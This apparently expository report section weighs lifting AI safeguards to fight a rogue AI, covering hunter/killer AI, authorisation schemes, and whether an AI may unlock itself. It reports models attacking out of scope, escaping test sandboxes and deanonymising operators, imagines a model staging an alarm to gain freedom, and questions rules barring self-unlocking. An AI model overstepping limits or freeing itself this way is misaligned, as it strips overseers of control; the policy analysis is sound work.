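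However, the test conditions are less artificial than they look for a tool that hunts a rogue AI across the internet. AISI lists the model's persistence, a very hard task, open internet access and monitoring not built for the purpose among the reasons its agents strayed. A hunt for the last hidden copy of an AI would probably involve all four.

The hunt would also involve many copies of the model. If each copy independently has a chance *q* of overstepping its limits, the chance that at least one of *n* copies does so is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. For ten copies, that chance is 48% at Sol's rate of 6.3% and 97% at Astra's rate. To keep it below 1% across 1,000 copies, the incumbent would need a rate of about 1 in 100,000 per copy, and showing this with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 test runs without a failure. Those runs would cover only the situations tested, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra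 System Card* (2026) makes the general point that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Copies that read one another's messages, as AISI's agents did, would not be independent, so overstepping would start less often than the formula implies but involve more copies when it did.

### Restrictions that guard against both dangers

The test for classifying a restriction is whether the developer would still want it if every user were honest. Cyber classifiers are meant to guard against misuse by people seeking help with attacks, but AISI notes that OpenAI's standard safeguards are also meant to block the kind of unrequested attack that Astra carried out. A provider that switches the classifiers off for an honest hospital therefore also loses a check on the model.

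Several of the restrictions that matter in an emergency are mixed in this way.

| Restriction | Main danger it guards against | What a confirmed emergency settles |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal to analyse attack logs | Misuse | Nearly everything, since the model only returns text |
| Classifier that blocks the writing of attack code | Misuse, and attacks the model starts itself | Who is asking |
| Ban on acting inside a customer's network | Both | Who is asking and whether the owner consents |
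| Human approval for each outside action | Misalignment and ordinary mistakes | Nothing, though waiting costs more |
| Decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra | Misalignment | Nothing |

Hugging Face's log analysis in July belongs in the first row. An unreliable model could have given a wrong or misleading answer, but the staff could have checked it against the log or with a second model, and the model could not have attacked anyone by writing a summary. Providers could have lifted the block for Hugging Face with very little added risk. The agents on the other side were already running with reduced refusals.

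In the mixed cases, a provider can often lift the part of a restriction that concerns the user and keep the part that concerns the model. It could let a verified hospital's agent examine malware and test the hospital's own machines, while a control outside the model blocks connections to any other network. The hospital loses little, because it has no right to act on other people's machines. The control works best in the network, because Astra did not always stay within limits written into its instructions.

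Trained refusals are harder to remove selectively, because a model trained to refuse nothing may also become less reluctant to harm outsiders without being asked. A developer that keeps such a version for emergencies therefore needs to test how it behaves when an honest user gives it a frustrating task, as well as how much it will help a dishonest user.

### Hunter/killer AI and digital vermin

A tool that pursues a rogue AI through other people's computers would need nearly every misalignment safeguard lifted at once. The most detailed analysis of such tools is *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), by Vermeer of RAND. He asked what the United States could do alone and at short notice about a rogue AI that had spread worldwide and threatened catastrophe.

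He compared AI tools with two blunter options. One was to detonate nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse would disable electronics on the ground. He estimated that covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong enough pulse would take about 150 detonations. The machines might still not fail, and there was a serious risk that other nuclear powers would mistake the detonations for an attack. The other option was to shut down the internet, but it has too many alternative routes for a complete shutdown, and people would need it to organise their own response. He thought AI tools were more likely to work than these options, but called them highly speculative.

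Vermeer credits his RAND colleague Edward Geist with the idea of digital vermin, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. He writes that they would need advanced hacking ability to establish themselves on new systems, and would have to modify themselves well enough to compete with the rogue AI. Ideally, they would also have a built-in kill switch for use after the crisis.

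He treats the kill switch as optional, partly because stopping the rogue might matter more than cleaning up afterwards, and partly because the rogue might find the switch and use it. His reasoning holds if the alternative is extinction. But a program that spreads by itself, rewrites itself and cannot be stopped is very close to what defenders would be fighting, even if it only wastes computing power. It would also slow down machines at hospitals and power companies.

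Vermeer says a hunter/killer AI, which would remove the rogue instead of starving it, would need at least advanced hacking ability, enough capability to disrupt, contain or eradicate an adversary that adapts, and lasting human control or effective alignment with people. He takes the hacking ability for granted, because by then somebody would already have built a rogue AI that had it. He questions whether the other two are compatible, since a hunter without the rogue's independence may be unable to compete with it. Developers could add guardrails, such as other AI systems that supervise the hunter, but these might slow it too much to win.

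This doubt is hard to reconcile with Vermeer's description of these systems as tools, meaning narrow models whose ability to act for themselves has been removed or restricted. A hunter that needs as much independence as a rogue AI is no longer a tool in that sense. AISI's results are consistent with his worry, since the more capable Astra strayed more often than Sol, and Sol more often than GPT-5.5, but three models from one company are too few to establish a pattern.

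Vermeer counters that defenders could give a hunter AI far more computing power than a rogue AI could get. The rogue would have to steal it from scattered devices and overcome their defences, whereas the hunter could use whole data centres. He thinks this advantage might outweigh the burden of keeping the hunter under control, if capability depends on computing power.

In the worked example of the escaped agent, the incumbent still had about 60 times the agent's computing power after four weeks. If effectiveness rises in proportion to computing power, guardrails could make the incumbent's hunter 60 times less effective and it would still match the agent. If effectiveness rises only with the square root of computing power, guardrails could make the hunter only about eight times less effective before it fell behind. Requiring people to approve every step could easily reduce its effectiveness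 by more than that against an agent that acts within seconds. So Vermeer's counterpoint is strong for parts of the hunt that many copies can share, such as scanning files, and weak for parts where the hunter must react quickly.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, is blunter about control and expects that a hunter/killer AI would probably need to be as unconstrained as the rogue AI to be effective. He reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication, so his view is not wholly independent support for Vermeer's, and neither of them offers an experiment. He also disagrees with Vermeer about when to use such a tool.

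Gruetzemacher divides the response into containment and threat neutralisation. Containment cuts the rogue AI off from the data centres, networks, robots, production and power it needs to survive. Neutralisation then removes the AI before anyone relaxes those measures, because relaxing them too early would put the defenders back where they started. Vermeer proposes hunters and vermin for containment, but Gruetzemacher thinks they would be more useful for neutralisation, because an incident has to be stopped quickly and they cannot cut off power or networks straight away.

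Containing the rogue AI before hunting it would give the developer time to test the hunter and leave the rogue with less computing power to fight back, so the hunter might need less freedom than Gruetzemacher assumes. If defenders had disconnected the infected networks, the hunter could not spread through them either, and somebody would have to install it on each machine. That would be slow, but it would restore the owner's consent and make the hunter more like antivirus software.

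Containment can itself cause harm. Gruetzemacher's most severe level, an emergency shutdown of power and other critical infrastructure, would probably disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people. He reserves it for cases where humanity is about to lose control of its future. Isolating one data centre is far less disruptive, but it works only if the rogue AI has not already left.

Neutralisation may also have no clear end, as in the worked example. Gruetzemacher adds that a contained AI could set hidden copies of itself to restart when the restrictions ease. The only sure remedies he offers are leaving the containment in place indefinitely or replacing the affected equipment.

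### Weighing the gain against the added risk

An emergency does not make an unreliable model reliable, but a large enough threat can still justify using one. The choice depends on three quantities. Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real, *r* the reduction in the chance of catastrophe if it is real and the incumbent lifts the restrictions, and *a* the chance of catastrophe that the unlocked system adds. The incumbent should lift the restrictions if

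*p* × *r* > *a*

Two alarms in the earlier example gave a 47% chance that the emergency was real. If lifting restrictions in a real emergency would cut the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 12%, the expected reduction is 0.47 × 8, or about 3.8 percentage points. Lifting is therefore worthwhile if the unlocked system adds 2 points of risk, but it makes catastrophe more likely overall if the system adds 5.

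The incumbent should lift restrictions once the probability that the threat is real reaches *a* / *r*. With the same figures, that threshold is 25% if lifting adds 2 points of risk and 62.5% if it adds 5. A third independent alarm that raised the probability to 99% would bring the expected gain to 7.9 points, enough to justify lifting in both cases. For the log analysis that Hugging Face wanted, the gain in a real emergency might be only 1 point and the added risk 0.05 points, so even a 5% chance of a real emergency would be enough.

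Under the rule, the added risk counts in full even if the alarm is false, because an unlocked system can do damage whether or not a rogue AI exists. The added risk should exclude catastrophes that would have happened anyway, and it should include the chance that people use the unlocked system to seize power, which is covered in "Who may authorise the lifting of restrictions".

The risk estimate should also allow for a staged alarm. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the model the incumbent is about to unlock caused the alarm itself to win its freedom. Such a model would be extremely dangerous once free, so suppose the chance of catastrophe in that case is 60%. If the added risk is otherwise 2 percentage points, the total is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 60, or 4.9 points. That exceeds the expected gain of 3.8 points, so even a small suspicion of the model reverses the decision. Suspecting an outsider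 of staging the alarm matters much less, because a false alarm from an outsider is no evidence that the model is malicious.

All of these inputs are guesses, and the added risk is the least certain. Test results such as Astra's 29.2% measure how often a model attacked something outside its scope in a simulation, and nobody knows how many such attacks would end in catastrophe. The reduction in risk is nearly as uncertain. Someone who shares Steven Byrnes's pessimism about restrained defenders would put it well above 8 points, while Christiano's assumption that the larger side can match its opponent's strategy implies a lower figure, at least while the incumbent's lead is large. An incumbent that cannot say whether the added risk is 2 points or 5 would learn more from testing its unlocked model before a crisis than from refining its estimate of the threat during one.

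### Partial lifting

Full lifting looks better than it should when compared only with doing nothing, because the incumbent usually has options in between. The next table applies the same rule to some of these options at *p* = 47%. The hunter's figures are the ones used above, and the rest are invented to show how the comparison works.

| Option | Reduction in risk if the threat is real | Added risk | Expected net gain |
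|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocked hunter on the open internet, lower estimate of added risk | 8 points | 2 points | 1.8 points |
| Unlocked hunter on the open internet, higher estimate of added risk | 8 points | 5 points | −1.2 points |
| Unlocked model used in isolation | 3 points | 0.3 points | 1.1 points |
| Narrow tools built beforehand | 2 points | 0.1 points | 0.8 points |
| More computing power for systems that stay restricted | 1 point | About 0 | 0.5 points |

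The hunter should have to beat the next best option. Compared with isolated use, it offers 5 more points of reduction but adds 1.7 or 4.7 points of risk, depending on the estimate. It is therefore the better choice if the threat is more than 34% likely to be real on the lower estimate, or more than 94% likely on the higher one. The smaller options can also run together. If their benefits added up fully, they would be worth about 2.4 points, which is more than the hunter is worth even on the lower estimate of its added risk. Some of the benefits would overlap, so the true figure would be smaller.

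Narrow tools are the easiest to trust, because their developers can test them without time pressure and leave out the ability to act independently. Examples include a program that recognises a known rogue model's files and a switch that disconnects a data centre when its traffic looks wrong. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers for accidental loss of control, such as several AI systems driving one another out of bounds, and thinks organisations could install them now without much political difficulty. He wants them to disconnect by default if they fail. Vermeer likewise argues that planning before a crisis would allow local and national responses that nobody could organise from scratch during one. Narrow tools handle only what their builders foresaw, however, and a rogue AI trying to evade them could change its files or disguise its traffic.

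In isolated use, the incumbent lifts the refusals but keeps the model in a closed environment. People bring it logs, captured software or a replica of the threatened network, and carry its findings out. An AISI test suggests that a model can do a lot under these conditions. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that AISI kept the internet off while two Astra models tried to take control of Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

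The network had no human or AI defenders, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The test also measured attacking ability, so it supports isolated use mainly for jobs such as finding the holes in a replica of a defender's network before the rogue AI finds them in the real one. Fifteen hours is fast enough for a threat that doubles every few days, but too slow for an attacker that moves as fast as OpenAI's agents did inside Hugging Face.

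Isolating AI systems is also harder than it sounds. AISI misconfigured a router in Zero Energy, which gave the models more initial access than intended. Anthropic's evaluations had an unintended internet connection, and OpenAI's agents got out through the program that fetched their software. All three organisations test AI systems professionally and had time to prepare. In another experiment, AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research, according to AISI. An incumbent that built its closed environment during the emergency would probably do worse, so it needs to have one ready that outsiders have already tried to break.

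People also have to check the model's output. A finding about which machine to repair is easy to verify, but a program meant for thousands of companies to install gives an unreliable model a way out of its isolation. The incumbent could limit the model to writing reports and have people or a restricted model write any software.

Giving restricted systems more computing power is the safest way to use the advantage that Vermeer identifies, because their behaviour does not have to change. AISI has found that raising the limit on an agent's computing power lets it solve harder tasks, so the gain is not only in speed. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy. AISI says that larger budgets could improve results, but it has not shown that any budget would make up for the difference between Sol and Astra.

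## Who may authorise the lifting of restrictions

Somebody has to judge quickly, using figures that are mostly guesses, whether the gain from lifting a restriction outweighs the added risk. That person may be wrong or deceived, or may want the unrestricted system for another purpose. As of December 2026 the decision falls by default to the company that built the system, because the laws and bills on AI emergencies are about stopping AI. The other candidates are a national government, an international body and the AI itself.

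### The always/never dilemma

Nuclear commanders have long faced a similar problem, which the political scientist Peter Feaver called the always/never dilemma in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992). Leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when the right person orders their use and never to work otherwise, but most measures that serve one aim harm the other.

The United States has tried several partial solutions for its nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s it began fitting its weapons in Europe with code locks, which keep a weapon from arming until someone enters a code. The locks stop a thief from using a weapon, but they also stop a commander who has lost contact with whoever holds the code. The two-person rule forbids anyone to handle or launch a weapon alone, but it also prevents a launch if one of the two is dead or refuses. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower authorised some senior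 commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons without him in certain emergencies, for example if an attack had cut them off. That made retaliation more certain, but it also gave more people the power to start a nuclear war by mistake.

All three have counterparts in AI. A developer could keep an encrypted file of a version of its model that does not refuse requests. A standard cryptographic method can split the key among three holders so that any two of them, but no one alone, can open the file. Vetting defenders before an attack, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, is a form of advance delegation.

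Suppose each key-holder has a 10% chance of being unreachable or wrongly refusing in a real emergency, and a 5% chance of wrongly approving in a false one. If their mistakes are unrelated, the rules compare as follows.

| Who must approve | Chance that a real emergency gets no release | Chance that a false emergency gets one |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 10% | 5% |
| Both of two people | 19% | 0.25% |
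| Any two of three | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| All three of three | 27% | 0.01% |

Requiring approval from any two of three holders is better on both counts than relying on a single decision-maker. As with several monitors, the advantage disappears if the same forged log would fool all three, so each holder needs their own sources of evidence. An engineer at the company, an official at a national cybersecurity agency and an outside evaluator would be a better choice than three of the company's executives.

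The comparison with nuclear weapons fails in some important ways. Unlike a nuclear weapon, an unlocked AI goes on acting by itself after someone has authorised it, so its controllers would have to keep approving or forbidding its actions for as long as it ran. Model weights are also a file rather than a physical object, so a code lock on one copy does not protect another copy that somebody has already decrypted. And "never" is too strict an aim for many AI abilities, which, unlike nuclear weapons, have everyday uses. Hospitals need malware analysis every week, for example, and releasing that ability by mistake does little harm. The dilemma is sharpest for the most dangerous releases, such as a hunter/killer AI.

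### The Roman rule for emergencies

In the Roman Republic, when the Senate judged that the state was in danger, it advised the consuls, the two chief magistrates, to appoint a dictator. One of the consuls named him, by custom choosing someone other than himself. The dictator then had authority over both consuls for at most six months. Because the people who declared the emergency did not receive the emergency powers, they had little reason to invent an emergency.

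Applied to AI, the rule would bar an incumbent company that wants to run an unrestricted model from certifying the emergency itself. It would also bar a defence ministry that wants the model from being the sole judge of whether the country needs it. For example, an agency could declare the emergency, and the company could operate the model under conditions set by the agency.

This separation is harder for AI than it was for Rome. A senator could see an army approaching, but few people outside the leading companies can judge whether an AI is out of control, and officials in RAND's exercise expected to depend on those companies. If an agency relies on the incumbent for its evidence, its declaration of an emergency is only a formality. The incumbent also always holds the weights, so it can act without being appointed. Only a technical lock such as the split key would prevent this.

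Rome's rule on dictators broke down when a commander no longer depended on the people who appointed him. Sulla in 82 BC and Caesar in the 40s BC had armies loyal to them, and both became dictators without the old six-month limit. An AI company that became strong enough to ignore its government would be in a similar position.

### A small group with sole access

People who control an unrestricted system in an emergency might use it to seize power. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could do this with AI that outperforms top human experts in skills such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking. Today even dictators need soldiers and officials to keep them in power, and these people can refuse orders. Replacing them with AI could remove that check.

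Davidson and colleagues identify three ways AI could enable a coup. Leaders could build an AI workforce loyal only to them. Someone could hide a secret loyalty in a system that others trust. Or a few senior people could gain exclusive access to the strongest AI capabilities and use them to increase their power until they could stage a coup. The summary of *AI-enabled coups* names leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to attempt one. Largely the same people would authorise lifting restrictions in an emergency.

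An emergency could create exclusive access without anyone planning it. The incumbent would give its strongest system to a small trusted group, keep the details secret from the rogue AI and remove refusals that slowed the work. Some of those refusals would have stopped the system from helping with a coup, so a developer that prepares an emergency version should keep the refusal to help anyone seize power.

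A coup might also help a misaligned AI. In the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter argued that people who use AI to seize power would have to trust it, because they could not easily use other people to control it. The AI could then take power for itself. Removing human checks to act faster thus increases the risk of misbehaviour by the model as well as by its users.

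In the earlier example, an unlocked hunter had an expected gain of 3.8 percentage points and, on the lower estimate, an added risk of 2 points. If leaving one executive in sole control added 2 more points through the chance of a power grab, releasing the hunter would raise the chance of catastrophe by about 0.2 points overall. If shared control cut that extra risk to half a point, releasing it would lower the chance of catastrophe by about 1.3 points. These figures are invented, but they show that whether releasing the hunter is worthwhile can depend on who controls it.

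To prevent coups, Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects write and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share frontier systems with several stakeholders. They also recommend that governments set principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee frontier projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

Sharing is the hardest of these to reconcile with a secret reserve, because each additional organisation that holds an unrestricted model is another that spies could steal it from. Much of the benefit may be available without sharing the weights, if outsiders can watch everything the unlocked system does and shut it off. An audit for secret loyalties must be done before the emergency, because it could take far longer than the emergency allows.

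### The company

The developer knows its model best and can act fastest. OpenAI took only about a day to widen Hugging Face's access, and neither company has mentioned any outside approval. When a developer helps a customer on the customer's own machines, the customer's consent gives the developer most of the legitimacy it needs.

The company has no comparable basis for acting on anyone else's machines. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, makes unauthorised access a crime and contains no general exception for private defenders with good intentions. The chief executive in the worked example therefore could not lawfully send a hunter into a hospital's servers on her own authority, even in her own country.

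A company's judgement is also easily distorted. Wider access brings in revenue, so a company may welcome an emergency that justifies a release it already wanted. Someone could deceive it with staged evidence, and if its chief executive wanted power for himself, he would be the one deciding. Rivals may add pressure, particularly if the company's rules allow it to relax safeguards when competitors do (see "Rules for lowering safeguards and for restoring them").

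Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose checks that would fit the decision to lift restrictions. They define control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop the action while stopping it still matters. They want a named person behind every consequential decision. Before anyone acts, someone whose pay does not depend on the outcome should challenge the decision, and a written record of the decision should include the result of that challenge. They compare this with a rocket launch, where each station can halt the countdown with a single "no-go".

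Letting any one person veto a launch works because waiting is usually safe. During an attack, waiting helps the rogue AI, and one frightened, bribed or unreachable person could block a necessary release. The any-two-of-three rule suits that case better. The record would still be useful because it would show afterwards who had believed what, and it can be a few lines long.

Rosenbacke and colleagues write that an outsider who disagrees with a laboratory can at present usually ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. Customers may have more leverage, because an AI company's software often runs inside other firms. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* asks whether the vendor or the customer's head of technology should shut the software down. The same question arises for lifting restrictions, where the customer has the better claim to decide because an agent with more freedom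 could break the customer's systems.

### A national government

A government can claim the authority of elections and courts, gathers its own intelligence, and can sometimes authorise action on machines without their owners' consent. In April 2021 the US Justice Department announced that a court had let the FBI remove back doors from hundreds of American email servers without asking the owners first. In January 2025 it announced that the FBI had deleted PlugX, malware used by hackers linked to China, from about 4,200 American computers.

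These operations are the nearest precedents for an official hunt, but they were much simpler. The FBI used narrow deletion commands that it had tested beforehand, whereas a hunter AI would choose its own methods. A US warrant also does not settle what may happen on a server abroad, so a president probably could not give the chief executive in the worked example a right that the hospital's government would recognise.

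Governments can stop an AI quickly, as the June export controls on Anthropic's models showed. They have less experience compelling a company to lift restrictions, and the clearest attempt so far came in the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic.

During that dispute, in early December 2025, the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, asked Amodei a hypothetical question, according to *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026). If hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Anthropic's models could stop them, would the company refuse to help because it prohibited use with autonomous weapons? People familiar with the administration said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. Anthropic called that account "patently false" and said every version of the contract language it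 proposed would have allowed missile defence.

Landymore's *Anthropic Blowout With Military Involved Use of Claude for Incoming Nuclear Strike* summarises a Washington Post report of a similar exchange about a nuclear-armed intercontinental missile. In that version, a defence official characterised Amodei's answer as "You could call us and we'd work it out", and Anthropic again denied it. Both outlets report that the Pentagon used an emergency as a test case, but Amodei's answer remains disputed.

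In February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic until a Friday evening to accept "all lawful uses" of its models. If it refused, a senior official told Albergotti, the department would use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to force it to comply, and would label the company a supply-chain risk. Amodei refused. According to Hindustan Times' *Tech giant Anthropic vs Pentagon over how much AI can be used*, he agreed that the department "makes military decisions" but would not allow the models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. He objected to the weapons because he considered current AI too unreliable, so that limit was as much a safeguard against misalignment as a rule about use.

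The department did apply the label, and on 27 August a federal judge permanently blocked it. *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026) quotes CNN's report that Judge Rita Lin found Anthropic had been unlawfully retaliated against, in breach of the First Amendment, and denied due process. She also accepted that the military should have wide latitude in choosing which companies it works with. Going by those reports, the ruling leaves open whether a government may order a developer to lift a restriction in an emergency. Landymore calls the threatened use of the Defense Production Act legally dubious and thinks it would almost certainly have been challenged in court.

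An arrangement in which officers telephone a company during a missile attack would fail the "always" half of Feaver's dilemma, since an intercontinental missile arrives in about half an hour. Anthropic says it offered an exception for missile defence, which would solve this by delegating authority in advance for that narrow purpose. The Pentagon wanted the limits removed in ordinary times as well, with the department deciding when and how to use the models. There would then have been no separation between declaring an emergency and using the power, and most of the uses covered would have had nothing to do with an emergency.

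### Stopping and unlocking in current law

The most detailed proposal in the U.S. Congress is the House's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which would require large providers to keep the ability to stop a model, cut off users or shut the system down. After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company concerned to respond to a "covered incident" in proportion to the danger. Covered incidents include a system that interferes with an order to shut it down, hides its abilities or actions from a monitor, or pursues a goal that nobody intended. They also include unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or costs at least $100 million.

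According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the company would carry out the order itself, because the bill creates no switch for officials to press. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to comply in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail, and the company could take the matter to a federal appeals court.

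Every action the bill lists stops or limits AI. Because the bill says an order "may include" those actions, a Secretary might argue that other actions are allowed too. But an order could go only to the company whose system had the incident, so it could not make a second company release a stronger model to fight the first company's rogue AI.

The bill might even hamper a fight against a rogue AI. An AI that alters its own safety restrictions without its developer's or operator's permission would count as a loss-of-control scenario, and so might a defensive AI that exceeded its scope while pursuing a rogue one. The Secretary could then have a useful defender shut down in the middle of an attack. That would sometimes be the right decision, but the bill does not require the Secretary to consider the harm the defender was preventing.

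The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company does not offer to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack on Hugging Face would probably not have qualified, because it began in a test of an unreleased model. The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November.

The table compares it with the other main measures.

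| Measure | Position by December 2026 | Who would decide | Stopping AI | Unlocking AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (House) | In committee | Homeland Security | Yes | No listed power |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Senate) | Fast-track attempt failed on 16 September | The company | Yes | None reported |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (both houses) | In committee | A new federal department | Yes | None reported, and its pause would forbid some releases |
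| California's proposal | Not yet law | The state, if the company fails to act | Yes | None reported |
| White House accord | Signed on 29 September, voluntary | The companies | Companies promise to find and fix problems | No |
| US–China incident channel | Announced on 25 September | Nobody, as it only carries messages | No | No |

Senator John Kennedy's emergency button bill would leave AI companies in control of the button. He asked the Senate for unanimous consent to speed up the bill, and Senator Rand Paul objected that its requirement was too open-ended, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

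The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would affect a reserve more directly. During its pause on advanced AI, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune covered systems or deploy unreleased ones, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. An incumbent could therefore not train away a model's refusals for emergency use, or bring a shelved model into service, unless the final rules allowed it. The new department could order a dangerous system disconnected, modified or disabled, Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports. "Modified" is broad enough to include loosening a system's restrictions, though the sponsors clearly intend the opposite. Senator Bernie Sanders, who introduced the Senate version, already calls AI a national emergency and plans to revive the legislation in January, according to TechRadar's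 *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has proposed that the state be able to order a shutdown when a company cannot or will not contain a grave danger. The order would stay in force during court appeals, and independent experts would regularly test the shutdown procedures, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. The report behind the proposal acknowledges that models already running on independent servers would be hard to disable. Those are the cases in which people would most want to lift restrictions on a defending model, but the proposal as reported does not provide for this.

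In the White House accord, the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls, an internal oversight team, outside evaluators and an independent board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the accord is not a law and does not create a government-appointed auditor. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes a promise that models will not access technical systems "in unintended ways". If a model hunting a rogue AI broke into a hospital's server on its developer's instructions, it would be acting as intended, so the promise would not forbid the break-in. The accord does not authorise it either. The board committee could be a useful place to send an emergency decision, but its members would still belong to the company.

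The federal government's powers over releases are otherwise weak. The Standard reports that Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing for new models, and according to Fortune (2026), an order that President Trump signed in June made cooperation with government reviews voluntary. Stan (2026) reported in September that senators were also negotiating a bill that would let Washington block unsafe models, which would be another power to stop releases.

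This imbalance is partly sensible. A company can usually reverse the outage caused by a wrongful shutdown, while a wrongful release might be permanent. But the more dangerous decision is left with the fewest legal safeguards. None of these measures would require an incumbent to ask anybody before lifting a misalignment safeguard on its own systems.

### An international body

If a rogue AI has spread to dozens of countries, no single government has the right to act against it in all of them. An international body could give permission that the owners of the affected machines, or at least their governments, would have reason to respect. Its involvement would also make it harder for one country to seize power secretly, because rival countries would be watching.

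No such body exists. The United Nations has an advisory scientific panel on AI, and the UN Security Council can adopt binding measures against threats to peace. The Council can act quickly when its members agree. The day after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it condemned them and recognised the right of self-defence. But any of its five permanent members can veto a decision, and they include the United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading models.

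Those states could also misuse the process. A government whose own AI had escaped might delay a hunt to hide its responsibility. One that controlled the hunter might use it to search other countries' computers. The states could reduce both risks and avoid most of the delay by agreeing in advance on one narrow tool, limited to certain kinds of machines and open to inspection by all parties. Such an agreement would be difficult to negotiate, but Rosenbacke and colleagues recall that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites.

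The US–China incident channel is a much smaller step. Axios reported in September that the two countries had agreed on it, along with a continuing dialogue about advanced AI. The channel could help either government tell the other that a rogue AI was not a deliberate attack. Officials could also use it to request consent to act on each other's territory, but neither government has promised to grant such requests.

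### The AI itself

An AI with access to live logs inside the incumbent's network might recognise a rogue AI long before any person did. A defending AI that could lift its own restrictions would avoid a delay like the hours OpenAI's responders took to start stopping the runaway tests in July, and it could still act if the attack had cut off its human supervisors.

Nobody has given an AI the authority to lift its own restrictions, and a rogue could easily deceive it with forged logs or misleading arguments. An argument that works on one copy of a model will probably work on many, because the copies share the same weights. If 10,000 copies are on watch and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance per day of wrongly concluding that it must free itself, one would do so about every ten days. The model's judgement may also be faulty, and it would then be using that judgement to decide whether its own safeguards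 still applied.

Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models not to decide for themselves to lift safety restrictions. Neither company's published rules contain an exception for fighting a dangerous AI.

Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should think and behave, says Claude should not undermine human oversight or go rogue, even where going rogue would be good. Under the January 2026 version, Claude should report rogue behaviour by other AIs to the people it answers to. Its absolute prohibitions limit what Claude does and do not require it to stop others from causing the same harm. For example, Claude must never help with a biological attack, but it is not allowed to break its other rules to stop one. If Claude has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights or taken over its chain of command, it should stop helping and become passive, without fighting back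 or copying itself elsewhere.

Anthropic argues that people cannot yet verify an AI's motives. A trustworthy model and a dangerous one could both announce that they had to break their limits to save everyone, and people could not reliably tell them apart. If Claude never does so, people will know that any model that does is a problem. Anthropic admits that the rule will lead to worse outcomes in cases where Claude is right, and says it accepts this.

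If Steven Byrnes is right about restrained defenders, the passivity rule could do decisive harm, because the case where Claude would be right to act might be the one that matters most. A rogue AI could also exploit the rule by convincing Claude that its supervisors were compromised, which would disable a defender without having to defeat it. Anthropic could reply that a passive model at least does no further damage and that people can restart it. That is a good reply as long as some people are still able to restart it.

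OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, sets out a chain of command that puts the company's rules first, then those of the businesses that build on its models, then the user's. In the versions published in 2025, the model may consider the good of humanity when it interprets its rules, but should not act solely to benefit humanity unless instructed to. The Spec forbids the model to adopt aims of its own, such as avoiding shutdown, gathering resources or enforcing morality as a vigilante, and an AI that escaped its restrictions to pursue a rogue AI would probably be doing all three.

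The argument for this rule is that a model's goals should come from people who can answer for them, and that a model free to pursue the general good could justify almost anything. But the rule works only as well as the people at the top of the chain of command. If they are asleep, deceived or planning a coup, an obedient model either does nothing useful or does what they say. If the chain of command is stolen, Anthropic's rule is that Claude should become passive, whereas the Spec relies more on its fixed prohibitions to stop a model from helping with serious harm.

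Neither document guarantees how a model will behave. In AISI's tests Astra sometimes treated an automated reply as permission, so a model can break a rule against acting without authority while believing it has authority. Microsoft AI's draft code of conduct, which Rosenbacke and colleagues describe, addresses this more directly by prohibiting the company's models from ever expanding their scope without authorisation.

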